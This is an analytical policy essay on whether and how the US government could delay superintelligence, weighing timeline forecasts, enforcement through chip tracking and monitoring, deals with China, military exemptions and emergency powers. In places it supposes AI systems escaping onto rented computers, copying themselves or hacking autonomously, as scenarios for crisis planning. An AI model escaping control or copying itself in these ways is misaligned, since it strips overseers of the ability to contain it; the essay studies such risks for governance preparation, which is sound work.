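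In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that waiting 60 days before using each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. Researchers would lose less than 60 days of progress during each 60-day wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But these losses would add up over successive models.

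Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because both come from the same forecasting model, built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project.

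Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Lifland calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though the delay may be slightly longer.

In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might give researchers "an extra year or two" to make AI safer. The waiting period would not give them that much time unless the agency greatly extended it. Amodei also wants the government to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. That could add time, but nobody can say how much without knowing where the government would set the thresholds.

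A delay of about four months would rarely change which president has to deal with superintelligence, because superintelligence would otherwise have to arrive between late September 2028 and the inauguration on 20 January 2029. As an illustration, if it were equally likely to arrive in any month from January 2027 to December 2030, a four-month delay would move it into the next presidency in about one case in twelve, and a two-year delay in about half.

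A two-year delay is much harder to arrange, though. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, points out that without a global agreement, careful companies can pause only for as long as they lead less careful ones, and gives examples of two and six months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

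### What the forecasts imply

How long a delay must last also depends on when superintelligence would arrive without one. In November the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo helps run, forecast that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers during 2027, to the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which would be superintelligence or close to it. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

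Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will speed up its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They disagree mainly about how far AI can improve itself without more computing power. Kokotajlo thinks better AI will find better ways to use the same chips, which will produce still better AI, and that this cycle will repeat many times. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the cycle would continue for that long.

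The table shows how much delay each of three arrival dates would require.

| Superintelligence without a delay | Delay needed to reach the next president | Delay needed to reach a fully rebuilt government |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 1 year | 11 to 16 years |
| January 2030 | None | 9 to 14 years |
| January 2040 | None | 0 to 4 years |

The January 2028 row is close to the median of "early 2028" that *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The last row uses Erdil's date for full automation, which might come some time before superintelligence.

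If superintelligence would arrive in 2040 without a delay, Americans will vote for president three times before then, and agencies that started rebuilding in 2029 will have had eleven years. No delay would be needed for a new government to take office. A delay might give the agencies time to finish rebuilding, but it might also mean that superintelligence arrives after a bad government has replaced a good one.

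Even Erdil's forecast gives about a one in five chance that such AI arrives while Trump is president. The claim that a later government would do better therefore matters under both forecasts, but more than twice as much under Kokotajlo's.

Forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that AI would match the best AI researchers before 2029. In November, the whole group thought this was likely to happen in 2027, mainly because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be helping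 that much by November.

A model that failed to predict such a large change could be wrong again, in either direction. Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical of forecasts of short timelines. A government that timed a delay to end just after an inauguration could easily be off by a year or more.

A single arrival date for advanced AI can also mislead. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect very capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, the problems will be spread over several presidencies, and the current government will have to handle the first job losses and cyberattacks even if a later one handles superintelligence.

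### What a new president could do by 2029

Whether a two-year delay would reach a better government depends on one election. The likely candidates disagree so widely about AI that nobody can be confident the next president will be more willing to act than Trump.

The new president would also need time to fill senior posts, since recent presidents have often taken months just to nominate someone. If superintelligence arrived in March 2029, many of the officials responsible for dealing with it might not have started work. For the next administration to have its people in place, the delay would probably have to last until 2030, about three years from now.

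Two years could still be enough for a law to take effect. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the first half of 2027, its inspectors could be working before the inauguration, despite the 18-month wait. The next president would then not have to create an inspection system.

### An illustrative model of a long delay

The effect of a delay of ten years or more depends on whether state capacity recovers or declines. Suppose, for illustration, that the present government has a 20 percent chance of responding adequately to superintelligence. After a long delay, the chance might be 40 percent if capacity has recovered, 20 percent if it has stayed the same, and 10 percent if it has declined.

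The average depends on how likely each of those futures is.

| | Recovery | Flat | Decline | Chance of an adequate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present government | | | | 20% |
| Later government, hopeful view | 30% | 30% | 40% | 22% |
| Later government, gloomy view | 15% | 35% | 50% | 18% |

In the hopeful view, the calculation is 0.30 × 40 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.40 × 10 = 22, so delay helps slightly even though decline is the most likely outcome. In the gloomy view, it is 0.15 × 40 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.50 × 10 = 18, so delay hurts.

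To find the break-even point, let r be the probability of recovery and d the probability of decline. Recovery adds 20 points to the chance of an adequate response, decline takes away 10, and flat capacity changes nothing. The average change, in percentage points, is therefore

20r − 10d.

This is above zero when recovery (r) is more than half as likely as decline (d). The hopeful view meets that condition, since r is 30 percent and half of d is 20 percent. The gloomy view does not, since r is 15 percent and half of d is 25 percent.

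This rule also applies to the earlier illustration, in which agencies had a 25 percent chance of getting through two elections without new cuts. If capacity recovers only when agencies avoid new cuts through both elections, delay helps if the chance of decline is below 50 percent and hurts if it is above.

The threshold of one half comes from the assumption that recovery would add twice as much as decline would take away. If recovery raised the chance of an adequate response only to 30 percent, it would have to be as likely as decline for waiting to break even. Someone who thinks better of the present government should set a higher threshold, because there is more to lose by waiting. If the present government's chance is 50 percent, and a later government's would be 60 percent after recovery and 25 percent after decline, recovery would have to be two and a half times as likely as decline.

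"Recovery" here has to mean that the government's capacity grows relative to the problems it faces. Decline is therefore more likely than it would appear from a forecast of budgets and staff alone, unless the delay also slows the growth of the problems.

### Adding the other benefits and the harms

A delay does more than change which government is in office. To compare these effects, they all have to be in the same units, such as percentage points on the chance that AI turns out well. Suppose that an adequate response raises this chance by 50 points. A 2-point change in the chance of an adequate response is then worth only 1 point. The value of a delay is

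half the change in the chance of an adequate response + other benefits − harms.

| Illustrative case | Change in adequate response | Worth | Other benefits | Harms | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful view, little useful research | +2 | +1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Gloomy view, successful research | −2 | −1 | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| Recovery very likely, little useful research | +11 | +5.5 | 1 | 3 | +3.5 |

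The delay in the top row reaches a slightly better government but isn't worth it. The delay in the middle row is worth it even though the later government is worse, because ten years of safety research remove 5 points of risk, or half a point a year. The government matters most in the last row, where recovery has a 60 percent chance and decline only 10 percent. Someone who thinks recovery and decline are roughly balanced should therefore decide whether to delay mostly on other grounds.

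Amodei and Lifland both think more time for research would be valuable, but they disagree about how much time researchers need. Amodei thinks current models can teach researchers a lot about how to build AI well, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. On Lifland's view, a long delay has large benefits that don't depend on who is president.

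The harms of a delay also depend on its length. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress currently depends on heavy investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors off and be hard to reverse. A pause meant to last ten years could then last far longer, and wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This is a reasonable worry about a complete halt, but a weak objection to a wait of 60 to 90 days, because companies could keep selling their existing models.

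If AI turns out to be less transformative than Kokotajlo fears, a delay would postpone its benefits and prevent no catastrophe. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that if governments had slowed AI down ten years ago, there would be no AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Another reader replied that AlphaFold does one narrow job, so a sensible rule would have exempted it. The first answered that AlphaFold uses the same kind of neural network as other AI, and doubted that a rule would have distinguished between them. The harm from a delay therefore depends partly on how carefully the current government writes the rules.

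### What else changes during a wait

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later two, researchers have eight or eighteen more years to work out how to handle advanced AI, and governments and companies get used to weaker AI first. Progress after automation is also probably slower, which gives institutions more warning.

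But a longer delay would make China more likely to lead, because it would have time to make its own advanced chips. The world would also spend more years exposed to dangers that superintelligence might help to prevent, such as engineered pandemics and a war between great powers.

Two Forethought researchers each made rough estimates of the chances that, if humans keep control of AI, the world would avoid rule by a tiny group, avoid other catastrophes, leave people with good values in power and let those people think carefully. When they multiplied these chances together, the expected value of the future was 30 to 50 percent higher if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, and more than 50 percent higher than if it came in 2045. By these estimates, a moderate delay is better than a short or very long one, but the researchers warn that they might have ranked the dates differently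 on another day.

Part of that result depends on an assumption that the case for delay needs to prove. One of the researchers put the risk of an AI-assisted coup in the United States, if it dominated AI, at 22 percent in 2027 and 10 percent in 2035, partly because the world would be better prepared. If American institutions got no better and the risk stayed at 22 percent, then by the same calculation the future would still be more valuable in 2035 than in 2027, but by about 19 percent instead of about 30 percent.

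Forethought was also comparing forecasts, not the effects of a deliberate delay. If AI takes until 2035 because it is hard to build, progress will probably stay slow afterwards. But if governments hold it back until then, companies may have plenty of chips and ideas ready, and progress could be very fast once the limits end. A delay would still give people time to learn and adapt, but it might not give institutions more warning at the most dangerous stage.

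China's share would depend on who delayed. If the United States delayed alone, it would fall behind sooner than in Forethought's forecasts. A joint delay with China might preserve the American lead for a while, but it would require political as well as technical work. Another Astral Codex Ten reader suggested that American politics might be less polarised in ten years, but that an agreement with China would have to come within three or four.

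### How a short delay could still help

If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a better civil service in 2040 will come too late to help. Jurkovic thinks people should now concentrate on plans that could succeed within six to twelve months. The federal government could do some useful things in that time, and even a few months could help if officials knew what to prepare.

Mengesha and colleagues use capability-based planning to decide what a government should prepare to do. They start with a wide range of possible crises and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each one. They describe each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". Most governments instead rank dangers by how likely and harmful they are, then prepare for the ones at the top.

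Raters then answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each crisis: whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether it is indispensable. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. A government can use the answers to pick capabilities that help in many futures or capabilities it would need only in the worst ones.

If a model escaped onto rented computers, for example, officials would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what legal power would let it shut the computers down. A small team could write answers to those questions within weeks. If no such power existed, the team could draft a law granting it before it was needed.

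The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that such work would matter, because most of the capabilities they rated would not be ready in time without it. Getting institutions to act together and working with other countries were useful in the most crises but rarely ended one by themselves. Getting institutions to act together was decisive in only 4 percent of the scenarios, while the power to contain a model already in use was decisive in 32 percent. The capabilities needed only for the very worst cases were containing computing power, models, their use and the infrastructure they run on. Because the pilot rated so few capabilities, its results are better as a guide to what officials should check than as a ranking of what to buy.

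Small improvements can add up when a response needs many capabilities to work at once, as in some of the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90 percent chance of working, all 12 will work only about 28 percent of the time. If a few months of rehearsals and repairs raised each chance to 97 percent, that figure would rise to about 69 percent. But if one capability were missing, improving the other 11 would achieve nothing, so officials should fill that gap first.

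Some preparations would take longer than a 90-day delay. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND for the United States to track computing power, develop technology to verify agreements, build up regulatory expertise and write "break-glass" plans for emergencies. In 90 days, officials could write the plans and might get basic information about computing power from the largest cloud companies, but they could not train a new generation of regulators.

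Anthropic's recent delay gives some idea of what an organisation can do in a few weeks. Amodei says the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, and a company can reassign its engineers far more easily than the government can. Anthropic also had specific work to do during the delay. The president's AI task force could give the government similarly specific tasks when it reports around 1 February 2027.

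In the illustrative model, a long delay raised the chance of an adequate government response from 20 to 22 percent on the hopeful view. If four months of preparation raised it to 25 percent, the short delay would help more than the long one. That benefit wouldn't depend on who wins any election, but the current administration would have to do the preparation.

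## Why a delay depends on the government that imposes it

If the United States delayed AI until it had a better government, the present government would have to design and enforce the delay. If the delay began in early 2027, President Trump would oversee its first two years. Distrust of his administration is a reason to wait for the next one, but it is also a reason to doubt that this one would manage the delay well.

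A government's inability to handle AI's social problems would defeat the case for delay only if restraining AI companies took the same abilities. In 2020 the federal government developed vaccines quickly but was slow to pay unemployment benefits. Similarly, it might be able to stop a few companies from training larger models even if it doesn't know how to support millions of displaced workers.

Companies could manage a short delay without the government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to spend its lead on extra precautions, because this requires no new agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But such leads last only months. In September, Wright (2026) observed in *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* that the leading companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train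 and release new models. Any company that stopped alone would probably lose customers.

A few foreign governments might have more leverage. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on American military protection and would hesitate to cut off American companies against the US government's wishes. A delay of several years would therefore need the US government.

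### What enforcement requires

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt frontier AI, and describes what a lasting halt would involve. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that lets smaller training runs produce stronger models. China would have to do the same, and each country would need to check on the other. Slowing AI down would take largely the same inspectors and equipment as halting it, unless governments relied on companies' own reports.

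The last column of this table is a judgment from the government's record so far.

| Task | What it takes | How ready the government is |
|---|---|---|
| Telling companies to stop | An order with a sound legal basis | It restricted two companies' models in June 2026, but on doubtful authority |
| Finding large computing sites | Sales records, satellite images, data on electricity use | Probably able to find most of them |
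| Checking what the chips are doing | Monitors that another state can't tamper with | The technology is not ready |
| Inspecting companies | Staff who understand unreleased research | CAISI has few of them |
| Reaching a deal with China | Diplomats, intelligence and mutual inspections | No such deal exists |
| Deciding when to end the delay | A trusted measure of danger | Nobody has one |

Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they leave no sales records, and governments may refuse to let anyone inspect chips at military sites.

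Checking what the chips are doing is harder than finding them. Monitors would have to tell training apart from the everyday use of existing models, which Barnett would still allow. If the two countries didn't trust the monitors, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that they're off, but then nobody could use the existing models.

Barnett would concentrate on training because it takes far more hardware than running a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. A leading downloadable model is about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch even small groups of chips, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Enforcement is therefore much easier before anyone has trained a dangerous model than afterwards.

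A deal with China would need intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted them under the START treaties on nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. A ban without inspections can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. An American president would also need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a formal treaty.

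Lifland thinks the government should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei relies much less on a deal with China and calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They differ partly because Lifland doubts that the American lead is long enough for the safety research.

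Deciding when to end the delay probably takes the most government capacity, because officials would have to judge scientific claims from companies that would profit by resuming. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who then had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, proposed in *We're Not Ready* that work resume when researchers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again before they went beyond that point. Karnofsky thought this cycle might have to last decades. The government would have to measure danger reliably and repeatedly stop companies from going further.

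A weak government might do better with a simpler rule. Lifland prefers capping the computing power companies use for AI research to Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities. Officials can count chips more easily than judge whether a model is safe, though a company might disguise research as work for customers. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, despite "many huge problems", because companies have even less reason than the government to weigh the public's interests accurately.

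### Grace's case for pausing early

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks even a badly designed pause would usually be better than none. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that over-regulating AI would do far less harm than under-regulating it, and that badly aimed rules would often just slow AI down, which she doesn't consider a serious harm.

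Grace also argues that a first pause would make later ones easier. Governments can't stop AI the moment they decide to, so they need practice before the pause that matters most. A first pause would build the necessary machinery and show the public, which dislikes AI but feels powerless, that institutions can control it. If governments waited until everyone agreed that models are dangerous, they would start far too late.

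This argument assumes that a government learns from a pause and keeps what it builds. Events in June 2026 give this some support. The podcaster Liron Shapira argues in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* that the precedent set by the order to Anthropic mattered far more than the order's poor reasons. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a model after a mere request. But neither intervention stopped a company from training new models or led to a law.

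The US government ran an excellent Covid-19 vaccine programme in 2020 but later wound down projects that used the same technology, so a government can lose what it learns. The pandemic also left many people less willing to accept restrictions. A pause on training frontier models would disrupt ordinary life much less than a lockdown, because people could keep using the models they had, but investors and AI companies would still have good reason to organise against a second pause.

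### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, which Barnett gives as another reason to act early. Barnett identifies fifteen ways this could happen, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Examples | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of chips | Smuggling, tampering with monitors | 0 | 2 | 1 |
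| Limits on training stop working | Better algorithms, training spread over many small sites | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous models exist | Theft or release of a model, models that copy themselves | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Politics turns against restraint | Company lobbying, dependence on AI, war between the US and China | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A better government could fix three of the four reversible routes, which are political: company influence, refusal to accept inspections, and unwillingness to enforce the rules. But even a government worth waiting for could not make people forget an efficient algorithm or recover every copy of a stolen model.

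Barnett's estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year, show how fast this could happen. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. At a factor of 3, it would take about 11,000 chips in two years, around the time the next president takes office, which is still a large data centre. At a factor of 60, it would take about 28 chips, and hardly any government could find them all. With a range this wide, nobody can say whether the next president will have ten times less control than this one or almost none.

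Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He worries that if China stole a model during a period of very rapid progress, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

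Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act before the signs are clear. But that uncertainty makes it hard to show that any particular year is too late, and a government that is repeatedly told that this is its last chance to act may stop listening.

### Erdil's view that it is too early

Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel headlined his discussion with Erdil and Kokotajlo with the quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If that is right, a pause in 2027 would have weak support and might collapse before AI became dangerous enough to justify it.

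Erdil also expects the most powerful AI to arrive later than Kokotajlo does. If a pause can last only a few years and the greatest danger will come in the late 2030s, a pause now would end long before it was most needed.

Waiting assumes that people will come to understand AI in time and that the government will then act quickly. Even on Erdil's figures, there is up to a one in five chance that the most dangerous period arrives first. Waiting makes more sense if the government prepares in the meantime. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the country needs a workable plan and that it should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

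Bostrom also favours a late pause, though for a different reason. Once advanced AI exists, researchers can study the system itself and use it to speed up their work, so each month of delay improves safety more. In his models, pausing for months or a few years at that stage is often best. But Barnett's account of enforcement suggests that a late pause would be the hardest for a government to carry out, because the government would have to recognise the right moment, act within weeks, and control a model that already existed. An early pause would require less skill, but it would waste more time.

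### Leicht's case against the pause Congress would pass

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He objects to the pause that American politics would produce, which he expects to be much worse than the one in policy papers.

His argument begins with who would write the law. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley are at opposite ends of the political spectrum, and the groups drawn to a pause care about jobs, the environment, big technology companies and other issues. People worried about catastrophe are among the weakest of these groups, so they would lose most arguments over details. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries. They could pass a ban on American data centres quickly, but the treaty would take years to negotiate, so they would leave it for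 later.

Leicht argues that a pause without a treaty is worse than no pause, because chips, money and researchers would move abroad and the industry would start again where American voters had no influence over it. Even one country that refused to join the pause could become a haven. The move would sacrifice three advantages of the present situation: several private companies compete at the frontier, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a shortage of chips keeps progress gradual.

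The prediction about Congress is the strongest part of the argument, because Congress has often passed the easy part of a reform and dropped the rest. The pause also still depends heavily on Sanders. *Why does Bernie Sanders call for a pause on AI development?* (Millonte, 2026) reported on 4 December that he was asking Congress for a temporary halt to advanced AI development.

The prediction about companies moving abroad is weaker, at least for the first few years. A country that took these companies in would need enormous numbers of chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best ones. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Leicht is right that supply chains can move over time, so the argument about chips supports a pause of a few years better than one of fifteen.

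Leicht also wrote that Congress had no moderates who wanted a gentler version of a pause. There are now proposals for a gentler version, including Amodei's waiting period. Instead of a pause, Leicht suggests transparency rules and more state capacity first, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix whatever problems the audits find. He thinks the work on state capacity is "going pretty well", which is hard to reconcile with the turnover and secrecy at CAISI.

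Karnofsky's 2023 essay helps distinguish good partial pauses from bad ones. He thought an American law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and no treaty existed. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy, chips and algorithms kept improving, and the next party in power was likely to reverse it. He wasn't confident in either judgment.

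The present government could impose a delay most easily by executive order. That would be a poor way to wait for a better government, because a new president could end the pause on taking office. A law would last longer, but it would need the support of the Congress that Leicht distrusts.

### The objection that the government is too weak

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a casual online conversation with antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs, who argues against a pause because the government is weak. Antra thinks federal capacity is probably at its lowest since the Second World War. In antra's view, companies threatened by AI would use a pause to protect themselves, skilled lobbyists would shape the rest of it, and political operators would discard the experts' plans at the crucial moment.

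Antra also expects somebody to break a pause within three or four years. A country gains little from a nuclear weapon that nobody knows about, but it can use a secret AI system every day. Large amounts of computing power are already untracked, and the threat of regulation would scatter more of it. If antra is right about the timing, a pause could last just long enough to reach the next administration, but not nearly long enough to rebuild the agencies.

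The claim about capacity is overstated. The evidence on federal agencies shows uneven decline, and a government can restrict a few companies without being healthy overall. The point about secrecy is stronger, though for now, training a frontier model in secret would take a large data centre.

Antra asks why anyone would accept a pause with a 50 percent chance of good rules and a 50 percent chance of bad rules that do permanent damage. Whether to accept it depends on how bad the bad rules would be and how AI would turn out without a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 60 percent chance of turning out well with no pause and an 80 percent chance with a good one. If bad rules lower the chance to 50 percent, a pause gives an average chance of 65 percent and is worth the risk. If they lower it to 30 percent, the average is 55 percent and the pause isn't worth it. Antra accepts that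 someone pessimistic enough about the present course should take the bet.

### Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Some have little to do with the quality of government, such as campaigners becoming violent or losing credibility when no catastrophe follows their warnings. Others depend heavily on who runs the pause.

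| Danger | Failure of government behind it | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add paperwork but don't reduce the main risks | Poor design and lobbying | Limit something officials can measure, such as computing power |
| Development continues in secret or in less careful countries | Weak enforcement and diplomacy | The few chip factories make this difficult for now |
| Chips and algorithms improve, and AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | Rules that cover only training | Restrict research and chip production too, which takes more capacity |
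| A temporary pause becomes permanent | Leaders who always prefer to wait | Grace thinks people won't forget a technology this valuable |

Most of these dangers arguably come from failed pauses, so they are reasons to design and run a pause well. That argument is fair if the choice is between a good pause and none, but it is less useful to a voter deciding whether to support a pause that this Congress and this administration would design.

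Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials impose it for practical reasons than if a mass movement against AI forces it on them. This is a problem for Grace's hope of rousing the public, because the anger that made a pause possible could also make ending it politically dangerous, even after researchers had solved the safety problems.

### Exemptions for the military

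A badly led government could make a pause dangerous even if it enforced the rules well, for example by exempting national security work. If a law banned large training runs "except for defence purposes", a company could sign a Pentagon contract and continue the same training run with fewer outsiders able to see it.

Bostrom warns that such an exemption could produce AI designed more for destruction, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. It could also make a coup easier, because a small group of officials would control far better AI systems than courts, journalists or political opponents could use. The present government would have strong reasons to want an exemption after its dispute with Anthropic over military use, because a military programme would give it models without a company's conditions.

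A military exemption would also undermine a deal with China. Each side would suspect the other of using military sites to continue the race, and neither would want foreign inspectors inside its own sites. Supporters of an exemption could reply that the US can't stop building weapons while its rivals continue, which is true if there is no deal.

A narrower exemption would let the military use existing models but not train more powerful ones. Congress could also require inspectors with security clearances to visit military data centres and report to its intelligence committees. This would work only if those committees were willing to confront a president, possibly one from their own party.

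### Powers that outlast the emergency

A pause would also give officials new powers over computing and research, and governments don't always give up such powers. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. When the main export control law lapsed in 1994, presidents used emergency declarations to keep the controls in force for most of the next 24 years.

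Congress has trouble ending an emergency that a president wants to keep. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let both houses vote to end an emergency without the president's signature, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made that kind of vote invalid. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they didn't have the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

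A president could abuse even a temporary power to pause AI development. He could let an ally's company finish a training run while sending inspectors to a critic's. Officials could justify either decision by citing secret evidence.

At a November conference, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for now, since inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of huge data centres and leave home computers alone. But Hodak's warning would become more accurate as algorithms improved. If a few dozen chips could train a dangerous model, enforcers might have to search ordinary offices and monitor researchers closely.

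Congress could limit abuse by publishing the threshold that triggers a restriction, letting companies appeal to a court, and setting an expiry date. If Congress were gridlocked, though, a pause with an expiry date would lapse, perhaps at a dangerous moment, while a pause without one would continue after the danger had passed. An expiry date would therefore appeal more to people who mainly fear the president than to people who mainly fear AI.

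### Preserving the option to pause

The government could also build the ability to restrain AI without using it yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that it should hire experts, gather information, protect whistleblowers and write rules that officials can update quickly. They reason that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that starts only once the dangers are obvious will probably be too late. Optimists and pessimists could support the same preparations even if they disagree about how to use them.

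Barnett recommends similar steps aimed specifically at a pause:

- find existing AI chips, and fit new ones with devices that report where they are
- keep advanced chipmaking in a few countries
- develop monitors that can tell training from ordinary use
- require companies to report dangerous capabilities and incidents
- begin exchanging information with China

This makes relying on the present government less of a problem, because it would only have to collect information and develop tools for its successor, not decide whether to stop AI or when to resume. Officials would still have work to do, but they could do some of it badly without causing much harm.

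Winter and Bullock say taxpayers would bear the cost and the effects on innovation would be negligible. For a rough idea of the sum, raising CAISI's budget from about $15 million to $100 million a year would cost $85 million. Granting the export control bureau's request for enforcement money would add $179 million, though only part of that concerns AI. If the government spent an illustrative $500 million more on chip monitors and inspections, the total would be about $764 million a year, or one dollar in every 9,000 it spends.

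The burden on companies might be larger than Winter and Bullock suggest. Their proposals include mandatory testing, which is already a form of regulation. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer them towards renting computing power from large cloud companies. That would make chips easier to track, but it would give the cloud companies more power over their customers.

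Preparation also can't stop technology from reducing the government's control. None of Barnett's five steps prevents researchers from finding better algorithms or companies from training a dangerous model, and those are among the changes he considers almost impossible to reverse. The steps would help the government notice such changes earlier, but if a company came close to training a dangerous model in 2028, the present administration would still have to decide whether to stop it.

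A government could also abuse these tools. A register of every large group of chips would help a future president enforce a fair pause or identify companies to threaten. Congress could reduce that danger by letting officials collect the information now but requiring a new vote before anyone used it to halt development. That vote might be too slow in an emergency, so Congress could let the president impose a halt of, say, 60 days while it debated, and require its approval for anything longer.
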